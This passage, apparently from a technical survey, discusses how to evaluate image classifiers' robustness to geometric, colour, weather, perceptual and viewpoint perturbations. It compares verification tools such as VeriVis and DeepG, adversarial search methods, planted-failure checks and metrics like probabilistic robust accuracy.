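A search can also choose its points adaptively. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) search for the worst combination of several geometric changes, using a global optimisation method that needs only the network's outputs. They report finding the worst case for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with high precision, in a few seconds on average. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width.

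### Rounding rules that leave finitely many images

If the software moves each pixel to the nearest grid position instead of interpolating, many slightly different angles produce the same image. A tester can then try one angle for each distinct image and determine exactly whether any angle in the range makes the model fail. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced VeriVis, a tool based on this idea.

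As an image rotates, each pixel's position moves along a circle around the centre. Its rounded position changes only when the path crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis computes the angle of every such crossing for every pixel and sorts these angles, which Pei and colleagues call critical parameter values. The output does not change between two neighbouring angles, so one test per interval is enough.

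For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, they count at most 8,370 critical angles for an image 100 pixels wide, 95,496 for 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299. (Their introduction gives 95,496 for 299 pixels, but their detailed table and the trend in the counts place it at 224.) The count grows roughly with the cube of the width, because the number of pixels grows with the square of the width and the length of each pixel's path grows in proportion to the width. The paper proves a looser upper bound, which grows with the fourth power of the width.

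Scaling these counts to a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image and rotations of up to 30 degrees gives roughly 4,000 distinct images, only about five times the 775 points in the grid. With nearest-pixel rotation and no shifts, a tester could therefore compute robust accuracy exactly on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with about 40 million forward passes. Also allowing shifts of up to 3 whole pixels horizontally and vertically would require 49 times as many passes.

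Checking larger images is slow. VeriVis took 714 seconds per image to check rotations on VGG-19, an ImageNet network, and 1,864 seconds for shears. Brightness took 5 seconds, because shifting all pixel values by a whole number of levels gives only 200 settings in the range tested.

Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on all 100,000 images of the ImageNet test set, using four transformations with few settings. The share of images with no violation, meaning that the prediction never changed from that on the original image, was 28.5% for median smoothing, 31.0% and 34.6% for two filters that thicken or thin bright areas, and 32.8% for reflections. Top-1 clean accuracy was 70.7%. These shares include every robustly correct image, but also images that the network gets consistently wrong, so robust accuracy is at most these shares.

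They also compared VeriVis with a gradient method on brightness changes, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations. But each violation is one bad setting, and an attack needs only one to break an image, so a method that finds far fewer could still give nearly the same robust accuracy.

With bilinear interpolation, every small change of angle changes some pixel values, so no finite list covers all the images. Balunović, Baader and colleagues give this as the reason they could not use enumeration in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. A VeriVis result is exact for nearest-pixel rotation but does not transfer to a network that will receive interpolated images.

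### Proving what happens between the points

Suppose a tester knows that some quantity $f$ cannot change by more than $L$ per degree. Then on an interval of angles with centre $c$ and half-width $h$,

$$f(\theta) \;\le\; f(c) + L\,h,$$

and one evaluation at the centre limits the value at every angle in the interval. If $f$ were the margin loss, a value of $-2$ at a grid point and a limit of 1 per degree would rule out any error within 2 degrees of it. But limits on how fast a whole network can change are usually far too loose for this to work.

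Balunović and colleagues apply the idea to the pixels instead and leave the network to a separate verifier. Their system is called DeepG, and their own example follows one pixel of an MNIST digit as the image rotates from 0 to 45 degrees:

1. They sample the pixel's value at five angles, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, and get 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that lies below all five points and as close to them as possible, $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$.
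2. Between the sampled angles the true curve may dip below that line, just as a network may fail between grid points. DeepG limits how fast the gap between line and curve can change, and splits the range into smaller and smaller intervals wherever the limit still allows a large dip. It concludes that the curve falls at most 0.08 below the line, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. Lowering the line by both amounts gives $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$, which is below the curve at every angle. The same steps give a line above it.

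The two lines for every pixel then go to the verifier. With several parameters the lines become planes.

The tolerance matters more than the number of samples. For rotations of 2 degrees combined with scaling of 5%, DeepG with 100 samples certified 54.8% of images at a tolerance of 0.1 and 96.5% at a tolerance of 0.01. Using 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance raised this only to 98.2% and took 46 seconds instead of 1.2.

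The share of images certified depends on both the certification method and how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images the network classified correctly, while an older method that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each pixel certified 28.4% on the same network. For MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels, DeepG certified 46.5% of images on a network trained with random shifts and 77.0% on one also trained against PGD pixel noise. An attack with 100 random draws broke 4.0% of images on the first network and 1.0% on the second, so most of the difference in certification probably reflects how easy each network is to analyse.

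The main obstacle is computation time. On a residual network with 558,000 neurons, the verifier took 1,652 seconds per image for rotations of just 2 degrees. Cohen and colleagues reworked DeepG to remove the repeated splitting, which runs poorly on graphics processors. Their version finds the same kind of sampled line with a formula instead of a linear program, and computes the correction on a fixed mesh of angles. They report speedups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision, and apply the method to Tiny ImageNet networks that had no geometric training.

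*TSS* (2020) takes a different route and certifies a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the network's predictions. If the average favours one class strongly enough, no change to the pixels smaller than some radius $R$ can alter the answer. For rotations, the method samples many angles and computes $R$ around each rotated image. It then bounds the interpolation error, the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one:

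$$M = \max_{\alpha \in S}\; \min_{i}\; \big\lVert \phi(x,\alpha) - \phi(x,\alpha_i) \big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $S$ is the range of angles, $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the image rotated by $\alpha$, and the $\alpha_i$ are the sampled angles. If $M$ is smaller than the smallest $R$, the grid is provably fine enough for the certificate to cover every angle. The class probabilities come from random sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

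*TSS* doesn't have to account for interpolation error when images shift by whole pixels. It notes that trying every such shift is another option, especially with black borders, where its own theory for shifts doesn't apply. Its certificates hold for the smoothed classifier and don't establish the original network's robustness.

### Between the attack and the certificate

An attack proves that some images are not robust, and a certificate proves that others are. Robust accuracy therefore lies between the two:

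$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The attack's score is inflated by at most the difference between the outer numbers, and this limit requires no assumption about failure shares.

Balunović and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against rotations of up to 10 degrees. They sampled 100 test images and kept those that the network classified correctly. An attack with 100 random angles broke 10.8% of the remaining images, and DeepG certified 87.8% as robust. These percentages fit only if 74 images remained, of which the attack broke 8 and DeepG certified 65. That leaves one image undecided, so the network is robust on 65 or 66 of the 100.

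Cohen and colleagues report 65% certified and 74% clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, which matches these counts, so their figures probably describe the same network and images. Clean accuracy and the certificate alone left nine images undecided. A hundred random draws decided eight of them, using a tiny fraction of the computation the proof required.

A random attack that takes little compute is also almost exact in this case. With one parameter and a range of 20 degrees, 100 draws land a fifth of a degree apart on average. Ten draws over three parameters and a range of 60 degrees are much sparser, and in that setting the CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations was 21 points more accurate under the random attack than under grid search.

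For the MNIST network trained on random shifts and pixel noise, the bracket is much wider. The attack broke 1.0% of the images and DeepG certified 77.0%, which leaves 22% undecided and puts robustness on the correctly classified images between 77% and 99%. Reporting 99% would mean assuming that all the undecided images are robust. Only the undecided images need more work, and a tester can run a fine grid on them to look for an error and split the range of shifts into smaller pieces to give the verifier tighter bounds.

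A certified accuracy and a grid-search accuracy bound the true robust accuracy from below and above only if they describe the same network, images, parameter range, interpolation and border handling. A VeriVis result for nearest-pixel rotation can't be paired with a grid score for bilinear rotation, nor can a *TSS* certificate for a smoothed classifier be paired with an attack on the unsmoothed network. The widest rotation that *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* certifies on CIFAR-10 is 10 degrees, without any shift, so none of its CIFAR-10 certificates covers the 30-degree rotations and 3-pixel shifts of the grid experiments. For the networks in the first two tables, the grid search therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy with no matching lower bound.

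## Checking attacks when a grid is impossible

With three parameters, a grid of 775 points exposed many errors that ten random draws had missed, but each additional parameter multiplies the number of points. At 20 values per parameter, a grid takes $20^2 = 400$ evaluations per image for two parameters, $20^4 = 160{,}000$ for four, and $20^8 = 25.6$ billion for eight. At 10,000 evaluations per second, a test set of 10,000 images would take under 7 minutes with two parameters, about 44 hours with four, and about 800 years with eight.

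A coarser grid doesn't help much. If a tester can run 65,536 evaluations per image, eight parameters get four values each, and neighbouring points are a third of the range apart. The grid is then certain to find a box-shaped failing region only if the box spans at least a third of the range in every direction. A box of exactly that size fills $1/3^8 = 1/6{,}561$ of the perturbation set, so 65,536 random draws would hit it about ten times on average and miss it about once in 20,000 tests. The grid's guarantee therefore adds almost nothing to what random draws provide. Random draws would also usually miss a much smaller region, such as one that spans a tenth of the range in each direction and fills one hundred-millionth of the set.

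Researchers who study larger perturbation sets therefore compare one incomplete search with another, and the result depends on how different the searches are.

### Combined colour and geometric changes

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines five changes to an image. The attacker may rotate it by up to 10 degrees, shift its hue by any amount, multiply its saturation and its contrast by factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and raise or lower its brightness by up to a fifth of the full scale. Some tests add pixel noise as a sixth change. The order matters because darkening an image cuts some pixel values off at zero, and a later increase in contrast can't restore them. Five changes can be applied in 120 orders, so a grid with 20 values per change would take 384 million evaluations per image.

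The attack by Hsiung and colleagues runs gradient ascent on the parameter of one change, applies the result, and goes on to the next. The order is either random or learned. To learn it, the attack blends the changes with adjustable weights, updates the weights to raise the loss, and derives an order from them. They trained with seven steps per change and tested with ten, so the test is close to a matched evaluation. They also tried adjusting all five parameters at once.

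The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under the five changes, without pixel noise. The "all at once" column is calculated from the attack success rates in the paper.

| Training | Clean | All at once, learned order | One at a time, random order | One at a time, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| Pixel noise only | 87.0% | 46.7% | 31.5% | 21.3% |
| Combined changes, random order | 82.3% | 74.9% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
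| Combined changes, learned order | 82.1% | 74.5% | 69.9% | 66.6% |

The network trained on random orders scores 69.9% against the random-order test, which uses the training attack with three extra steps per change. Learning the order instead lowers the score to 66.0%. When pixel noise is added to the other five changes, learning the order lowers the score from 30.0% to 18.8%. For an ImageNet network, it lowers the score from 43.5% to 38.9% without noise and from 18.5% to 11.8% with it.

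Adjusting all the parameters at once gives an attack more freedom, yet it left the same CIFAR-10 network with 74.9% accuracy. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the larger number of variables makes the optimisation harder. Their one-at-a-time search also has a weakness, because it chooses a rotation by its loss at that stage and can miss an angle that lowers accuracy only after a later change in contrast.

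They also compared the one-at-a-time gradient search with a grid, keeping the order of the changes fixed. The search took ten gradient steps from each of five starting points for each of five changes, a total of 250 steps or about 500 passes through the network. It consistently found successful attacks on more images than the grid did. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite for rotations and shifts. The number of parameters is a likely reason, since even 1,024 grid points allow only four values for each of five parameters. Another possible reason is that the loss is smoother for changes in brightness or contrast, which do not move pixels across the image as rotation does.

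Hsiung and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the pixel-noise component alone. On CIFAR-10, their networks' accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 36.9% for a network trained on combined changes and from 53.3% to 44.2% for one trained on pixel noise alone, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 7. The combined tests use PGD for the noise to save computation, so scores such as 18.8% probably still overstate robustness.

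### Simulated weather and other corruptions

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built attacks that optimise the parameters of simulated fog, snow and other visual effects. Their elastic attack warps a 224-by-224 image by giving each pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, for a total of 100,352 parameters. Randomly drawn fog and snow hardly affected classifiers, while the optimised versions caused confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones. Accuracy in a worst-of-10 test on such effects would probably be close to clean accuracy.

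The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-UA, rules out matched evaluation. Developers may train on pixel noise or on anything else outside the benchmark, and the test then uses six attacks that they must not have trained on: fog, snow, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, a striped pattern called Gabor noise, and pixel changes with a limited total size. For each attack $A$, the benchmark computes

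$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the network's accuracy under the attack at distortion size $\varepsilon_k$. The denominator contains the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached at each size by training a standard architecture against the same attack.

One study trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks at various strengths or against several at once, and tested them against all eight. Raising the limit on pixel noise in training from 4 to 16 brightness levels increased the score against pixel noise from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score on the six held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

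Most of that fall does not come from an inflated score. Fog lies outside the perturbation set for pixel noise, so a network can fail in fog and still be as robust to pixel noise as its score indicates. Held-out attacks show how well robustness carries over to other perturbation sets, but they give little information about whether the search inside the original set found the worst case.

Matched evaluation also affects UAR, because the denominator is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the same attack. Suppose a network trained on fog scores 60% against the fog attack, but its robust accuracy is 40%. Another defence scores 30% against the same attack, and its robust accuracy is 28%. The second defence's UAR for fog would be 50, although the ratio of the robust accuracies would give 70. An attack that networks easily learn to resist without becoming robust therefore makes other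 defences look worse than they are.

ImageNet-UA varies the distortion size, which exposes defences that work only against small distortions. One network trained on pixel noise seemed to resist small elastic warping but failed against large warping. The benchmark's definition includes no check of whether more steps or restarts at a fixed size would change the score. Its attacks also push each image towards one chosen wrong class, and with 100 classes another class may be much easier to reach. For pixel noise, Gowal and colleagues found more errors by trying every wrong class in turn.

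### Perceptual distance

Another perturbation set contains every image that looks nearly the same as the original. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measure similarity with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images. When they asked people to judge pairs of images, the average LPIPS distance for each type of attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. The attacker may change any pixel as long as the distance stays below a limit $\varepsilon$, so the set has thousands of dimensions and a complicated boundary.

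They built two attacks for it. Perceptual PGD takes a gradient step and then moves the image back inside the limit if necessary. The Lagrangian attack lets the image leave the set and charges a penalty for doing so, maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin loss and $d$ the LPIPS distance. It tries up to five values of $\lambda$, each ten times the last, and moves the final image back inside the limit if it still lies outside.

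Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a fast version of the Lagrangian attack, which takes ten steps, raises $\lambda$ as it goes, and never moves the image back. The fast version can't serve as a test, because it can produce images that the attacker is not allowed to use. A score measured with it could fall below robust accuracy. The tests therefore used the two full attacks with 40 steps:

| Dataset and training | Perceptual PGD | Lagrangian attack |
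|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel changes of limited Euclidean length | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual, own distance network | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptual, AlexNet distance | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, manifold regularisation | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-100, pixel changes of limited Euclidean length | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual, own distance network | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual, AlexNet distance | 31.1% | 1.6% |

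On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a paper that used only perceptual PGD would have reported about 30% robust accuracy, but the Lagrangian attack reduced it to about 2%. Every test used a distance computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier. According to their formulas, both attacks take roughly 1,000 passes per image, so the difference comes from how they search, not how much computation they use. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with the AlexNet distance led manifold regularisation, a defence that does not train on attacks, by 18 points under perceptual PGD and by less than one point under the Lagrangian attack.

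The Lagrangian attack was slightly weaker than perceptual PGD against manifold regularisation. It also benefits from more noticeable changes. At the same distance limit, people called 27% of its image pairs different, compared with 9% for perceptual PGD. Both attacks stay within the distance limit, but the distance may understate how noticeable some of the Lagrangian attack's changes are.

Even the method of moving an image back inside the allowed set can change the measured accuracy. Under Perceptual PGD, one ImageNet-100 network had 45.2% accuracy when the attack moved images straight back towards the original, and 28.7% when it used Newton's method to look for a nearer allowed image. When the distance was computed with the classifier itself, Newton's method gave the weaker attack, with 49.7% accuracy compared with 43.3%, so a tester needs to run both variants to find out which is stronger.

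### Learned perturbation sets

Changes such as frost have no simple formula, but a generator can learn them from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of original and corrupted images. The model learns to turn an original image and a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a changed image. The perturbation set consists of all the images the generator produces from latent vectors within $\varepsilon$ of the centre. For CIFAR-10 the vector has about 500 entries.

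One classifier was trained with seven gradient steps on the latent vector, at a radius of 28, and tested with 50 smaller steps at three radii. At radius 10.2, it kept 55.6% accuracy, while a network trained on random samples from the generator kept 43.4% and one trained directly on the corrupted images kept 17.8%. At radius 2.7, the latent-trained and random-sample networks were much closer, at 72.1% and 68.6%.

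Raising the number of steps from 7 to 50 makes the test stronger but doesn't change the kind of search. The training algorithm starts every search at the centre of the latent space. If the test does the same, restarts would add nothing, and the search would miss an error that lies behind a dip in the loss. The results for perceptual distance suggest also trying a different kind of search, such as sampling random latent vectors and running ascent from the worst of them.

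Wong and Kolter also certified smoothed classifiers, trained separately from the one that scored 55.6%, by adding the random noise to the latent vector. At the highest noise level, they certified 39.4% of images at radius 3.9 and none at radius 10.2. The zero is partly due to the number of samples. With 10,000 noisy samples per image and their confidence level, the method can prove a radius of at most about 3.2 times the noise level, or 10.2, and it reaches that maximum only if all 10,000 predictions agree.

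The generator can also lead testers to overstate robustness, since the search covers only images that the generator can produce. The radius of 10.2 is the 75th percentile of the distances of real corrupted images, so a quarter of them are outside the tested set. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter checked a generator against rotations, scalings and placements whose true parameters they knew. A tester could also check the attack on this case by running a grid over the four true parameters and counting the errors the search over latent vectors misses.

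### Viewpoint

A photograph also changes when the camera moves around the object. Six numbers describe the camera's position and orientation, so a grid with 20 values of each would require 64 million rendered images per object. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes an earlier attack, ViewFool, that avoids the grid. ViewFool uses photographs from several angles to build a neural radiance field, a network that can render the object from new angles. It then adjusts a probability distribution over viewpoints to make the classifier do badly on images drawn from it, while an entropy term keeps the distribution spread out.

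This type of attack favours wide failing regions. If the distribution covers 20 degrees evenly and the classifier fails only within a 2-degree range, the classifier gets nine out of ten sampled views right and the average loss stays low. The paper itself criticizes ViewFool for not finding enough different bad viewpoints.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, replace the single distribution with a mixture of several Gaussians, so that one search can cover several bad regions. They use this attack, GMVFool, both as the inner maximization in training and to build ImageNet-V+, a large dataset for testing viewpoint robustness. A type of failure that GMVFool tends to miss will therefore be rare in both the training perturbations and the benchmark.

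ImageNet-V+ is a fixed dataset, so its viewpoints can't adapt to a network trained later. Ruan and colleagues also propose ViewRS, which certifies a radius for viewpoint changes, so their evidence doesn't depend only on attacks. For a stronger search, a tester could render each object at every whole degree of two camera angles, with the camera's distance and framing fixed. Covering 180 by 90 degrees takes 16,200 images per object, which is feasible for a few hundred objects.

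### Grids over one or two parameters

The same approach works for other perturbations. A tester varies one or two parameters on a fine grid and holds the others fixed. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, so testing every pair with 20 values per parameter takes 11,200 evaluations per image.

The tester can restrict the attack to the same two parameters and compare its score with the grid's. The difference measures how much the attack overstates robustness to those two changes. If ten gradient steps miss errors on 5% of images when only two parameters vary, there is little reason to trust them with eight. A close match is weaker evidence, because an attack that works on two parameters can still fail on eight, as the search over all five of Hsiung and colleagues' parameters suggests.

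Like the separate grids over rotations and shifts, these small grids miss failures that need several changes together. Such failures can be common, as the CIFAR-10 results of Hsiung and colleagues show. The standard network misclassified 4.8% of unchanged images. Attacking hue alone broke another 13.4%, saturation 1.2%, rotation 7.1%, brightness 3.1% and contrast 1.5%. Even if none of these groups overlapped, they would total 31.1%. The combined attack made the network fail on 55.8%, so at least 24.7% of all images failed only under a combination. For the network trained on combined changes in random order, the same calculation gives at least 4.9%.

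The values of the fixed parameters matter too. Setting them to zero tests the neighbourhood of the original image, which training usually covers well. A better choice is the setting at which the attack came closest to an error on that image, because the grid then starts from a difficult combination and can find an error that the attack narrowly missed.

### The worst result over several attacks

A tester can run several attacks and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues call the share of such images the union accuracy. It is never higher than the lowest accuracy against a single attack, and it can be much lower if the attacks fool the network on different images. One of their ImageNet-100 networks, trained on pixel changes of limited Euclidean length, scored between 22.8% and 56.6% against five attacks that changed pixels,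 colours, shapes or JPEG encodings. Its union accuracy was 12.3%.

Those five attacks cover different perturbation sets, so the drop combines the effects of new kinds of perturbation and better search. To check a search, all the attacks have to use the same set, and they should fail for different reasons. Combining random draws, a gradient search on the margin loss and a method that uses only the network's outputs is more useful than running three gradient attacks with different step sizes, because a flat loss surface would stop all three gradient attacks in the same place.

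A varied collection of attacks, each searching a small set of perturbations, can miss many errors that a good search of a larger set finds. The ImageNet-100 network that scored 32.5% against the union of the five attacks scored 2.4% against the Lagrangian attack. Nearly all the images that fell to the two attacks Laidlaw and colleagues examined, one on pixels and one on shapes, also fell to the Lagrangian attack, which succeeded on many others as well.

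### Worst settings from another network

Reusing attacks on other networks takes less computation. The tester runs a strong search against, say, ten other classifiers, saves the five worst settings for each image from each classifier, and tries all 50 on the network under test. This takes 50 forward passes per image, and the tester can reuse the saved settings to check several networks.

The check is useful when training has made the network's own loss surface misleading, because the saved settings were found using another network's loss surface. Tramèr and colleagues used transferred perturbations in this way to expose gradient masking in one-step adversarial training. If the saved settings make the network misclassify images that survived the direct attack, the direct attack is too weak.

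A network can resist every saved setting and still fail at others, because two networks may both fail on tilted images but at different angles. Adversarial training can leave a network in this position, since it removes the failures that networks commonly share before a network's individual ones if the shared failures cover more of the range. A fixed benchmark such as ImageNet-V+ has the same limitation for testing a new network.

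As with high-loss grid points, a tester can also start gradient ascent from the saved settings, which adapts them to the network under test.

### Planting a failure

The checks so far can reveal that an attack misses errors, but not how large an error must be for the attack to find it. A tester can measure this by planting errors of known size. This is easy with parametric attacks because the test software has the parameters that produced each image and can use them to decide when to alter the network's output.

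Scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and let $m(\theta)$ be the margin loss, which is positive when the network is wrong. For each image that survived the attack, the tester picks a secret setting $\theta^*$ and adds a smooth bump to the score of one wrong class. If that class is already the strongest competitor, the margin loss becomes

$$\tilde m(\theta) = m(\theta) + h\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

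If $m$ is about $-m_0$ around $\theta^*$, the network is now wrong wherever the bump exceeds $m_0$, which is inside a ball of radius

$$\rho = s\sqrt{2\ln(h/m_0)}.$$

In eight dimensions, a ball of radius $\rho$ has volume $\tfrac{\pi^4}{24}\rho^8 \approx 4.06\,\rho^8$. With $m_0 = 2$, $h = 4$ and $s = 0.3$, the radius is 0.35 and the failure share is about one in 1,000, provided the ball lies inside the allowed range. Ten random draws would find this failure 1% of the time, and 1,000 draws would find it 63% of the time. With $s = 0.1$, the share drops to about one in 7 million.

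The tester then runs the attack again, without using the bumps' locations, and counts how many it finds. If the attack finds all of 300 planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of failures of that size and shape. If it finds 240, it misses about one in five. Repeating the test with narrower bumps shows the width at which the attack stops working.

For random draws, the planted failures mostly test the software, because the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ already predicts the result. They would immediately reveal a wrong parameter range or code that checks only the last draw. Gradient attacks have no such formula, so planting failures gives new information about them.

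The bump has a clean slope that leads to its centre, while a real failure may sit behind a ridge or on a flat stretch. If training has distorted the gradients around the real failures, an attack can find every planted failure and still miss the real ones. For a harder test, a tester can fine-tune a copy of the network until it mislabels a chosen combination, such as low contrast together with a 6-degree tilt. Because this failure is part of the weights, the attack has to find it through the network's own gradients. But the tester no longer controls the failure's size and has to measure it by sampling densely around the chosen combination.

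A tester can first compare attacks on an ordinary network, one not trained to resist the perturbations, because it has many real failures to find. On the standard CIFAR-10 network of Hsiung and colleagues, searching all parameters at once left accuracy at 65.8%, while searching them one at a time reduced it to 44.2%. The first search therefore missed errors on at least 21% of the images. With this comparison, the tester can reject a weak attack before using it to evaluate a defence, though an attack that succeeds on an ordinary network may still fail on one trained to resist them.

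## Reporting that shows how far an attack is from converged

If a network scores 84.6% in a worst-of-10 test, it labels about 84.6% of images correctly at all ten random settings tried. That remains true no matter how many errors a grid search later finds. But a paper overstates the result if it calls it robust accuracy, which covers every setting in the range.

For some uses, the narrower claim about random draws is the right one. If a parcel passes ten cameras, each tilted at random, and one wrong reading sends it to the wrong city, the share of parcels that reach the right city is the worst-of-10 accuracy. For a scanner that reads each page once, accuracy on a single random draw is the relevant figure, and an error at one setting in 2,000 hardly matters.

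Both claims hold only for the distribution the tester sampled. People who feed pages into a scanner rarely tilt them by more than a few degrees, so uniform draws between −30 and 30 degrees mostly test angles that seldom occur in use. A camera whose mount has slipped by 17 degrees tilts every picture by the same amount. An image that fails only near 17 degrees then fails every time, although it fails on only 1/60 of uniform draws.

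### Between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put the two extremes on one scale. For settings $\theta$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, they measure

$$\lVert L\rVert_{\mu,q} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[L(\theta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this measure is the average loss over random perturbations, and as $q$ grows it approaches the highest loss in the range. If the loss is 5 at one of 2,160 settings and 0.1 at the rest, the measure is 0.10 at $q=1$, 2.3 at $q=10$ and 4.6 at $q=100$.

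Plain random sampling underestimates the measure at large $q$ because it rarely hits the settings that dominate it. Rice and colleagues instead sample settings with a probability that rises with the loss, gradually strengthen this preference, and take the geometric mean of the sampled losses. They tested the method on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling by up to 10% and crops of up to 4 pixels.

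Their figures allow an indirect comparison between random sampling and an adaptive search. For a standard network, 500 random draws gave an estimate of 3.87 at $q=1{,}000$, which is large enough to put the estimate within 1% of the highest loss among the draws. The highest loss the adaptive search found averaged 5.63, so the random draws fell about 31% short. For a network trained on random transformations, they fell about 35% short (1.30 against 2.02). The adaptive search had the advantage of about 10,000 steps per image, 20 for each value it kept. The shortfall in loss also doesn't translate directly into accuracy, because the loss can keep rising on an image that the network already gets wrong.

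Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a tolerance $\rho$ instead. An image passes if the network is right on at least a share $1-\rho$ of random perturbations. In terms of the failure share $p_i$ of each image,

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i \le \rho\big].$$

The choice of $\rho$ can change which network looks better. In the two-model example, model B leads 90% to 75% at a tolerance of 5%, but model A leads 65% to 60% at a tolerance of 1%.

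Robey and colleagues train for this measure by minimising the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with pixel noise of up to 8/255, their network reached a ProbAcc of 88.6% at a tolerance of 1%, compared with 82.3% for a network trained on PGD. Under a PGD attack, their network's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the PGD-trained network. Either network can look more robust, depending on which of the two measures a paper reports.

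One theoretical argument for tolerating failure on a share $\rho$ of perturbations is weaker when the perturbations are parametric. Robey and colleagues analyse two classes of normally distributed points in $d$ dimensions, with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The extra error from resisting all but a share $\rho$ of perturbations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, while the extra error from resisting all of them does not shrink. The reason is that a random perturbation in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one direction that would change the label, so it is usually harmless. A random draw of three parameters does not have this tendency.

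ProbAcc also requires enough draws. At a tolerance of 1%, an image with a failure share of 2% should fail, but with 100 draws it produces at most one error, and so passes, 40% of the time. With 1,000 draws it passes about 1% of the time.

ProbAcc also depends on which images are in the denominator. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues count only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise, and they report that the code of Robey and colleagues counts all images. By the first rule, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has a ProbAcc of 98.0% at a tolerance of 1%. Multiplying by its clean accuracy of 83.8% gives 82.2% of all test images, almost exactly what Robey and colleagues found for their own PGD-trained network. The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. A network trained on random noise has a ProbAcc of 94.9% by the first rule, three points below the PGD-trained network,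 but 89.4% when all test images are counted, seven points above it.

### When someone chooses the perturbation

An average over random settings is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker, who can search for a bad setting before using it. If 1 in 2,160 settings causes a failure, random search takes an average of 2,160 tries to find one. At 10,000 evaluations per second, an attacker with a copy of the network would need about a fifth of a second on average.

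Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except small, replaceable secrets such as fresh random numbers. They also give a reason to measure the worst case even when there is no attacker. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails, but a deliberate search for the failure might. If a determined search finds nothing, that result is evidence about every distribution of perturbations within the range, including ones the developers did not foresee, like the slipped camera mount.

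A worst-of-10 test simulates an attacker who has no copy of the network, gets no feedback and can make only ten attempts. A paper could justify a worst-of-10 score by describing such an attacker, but an attacker who sees the network's outputs after each attempt can usually do better than random draws.

Rice and colleagues object that the worst case can exaggerate the risk from regions so small that perturbations rarely fall in them. The worst case is also meaningless if the perturbations are normally distributed, because they can then be arbitrarily large. Worst-case accuracy therefore needs a bounded range, and it means little to a reader who doesn't know the bounds.

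### Advice written for pixel noise

Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attacks used to train it. This applies even to the strongest known attack for a given perturbation set, because training has tuned the network against that attack, which is probably no longer the strongest against it.

They also suggest random rotations and shifts as an extra test for defences that claim general robustness, because a brute-force search doesn't rely on gradients, which a defence can mask. They add that developers must not train on such tests. Rotations therefore can't serve as the extra test for a model trained with worst-of-10 on rotations.

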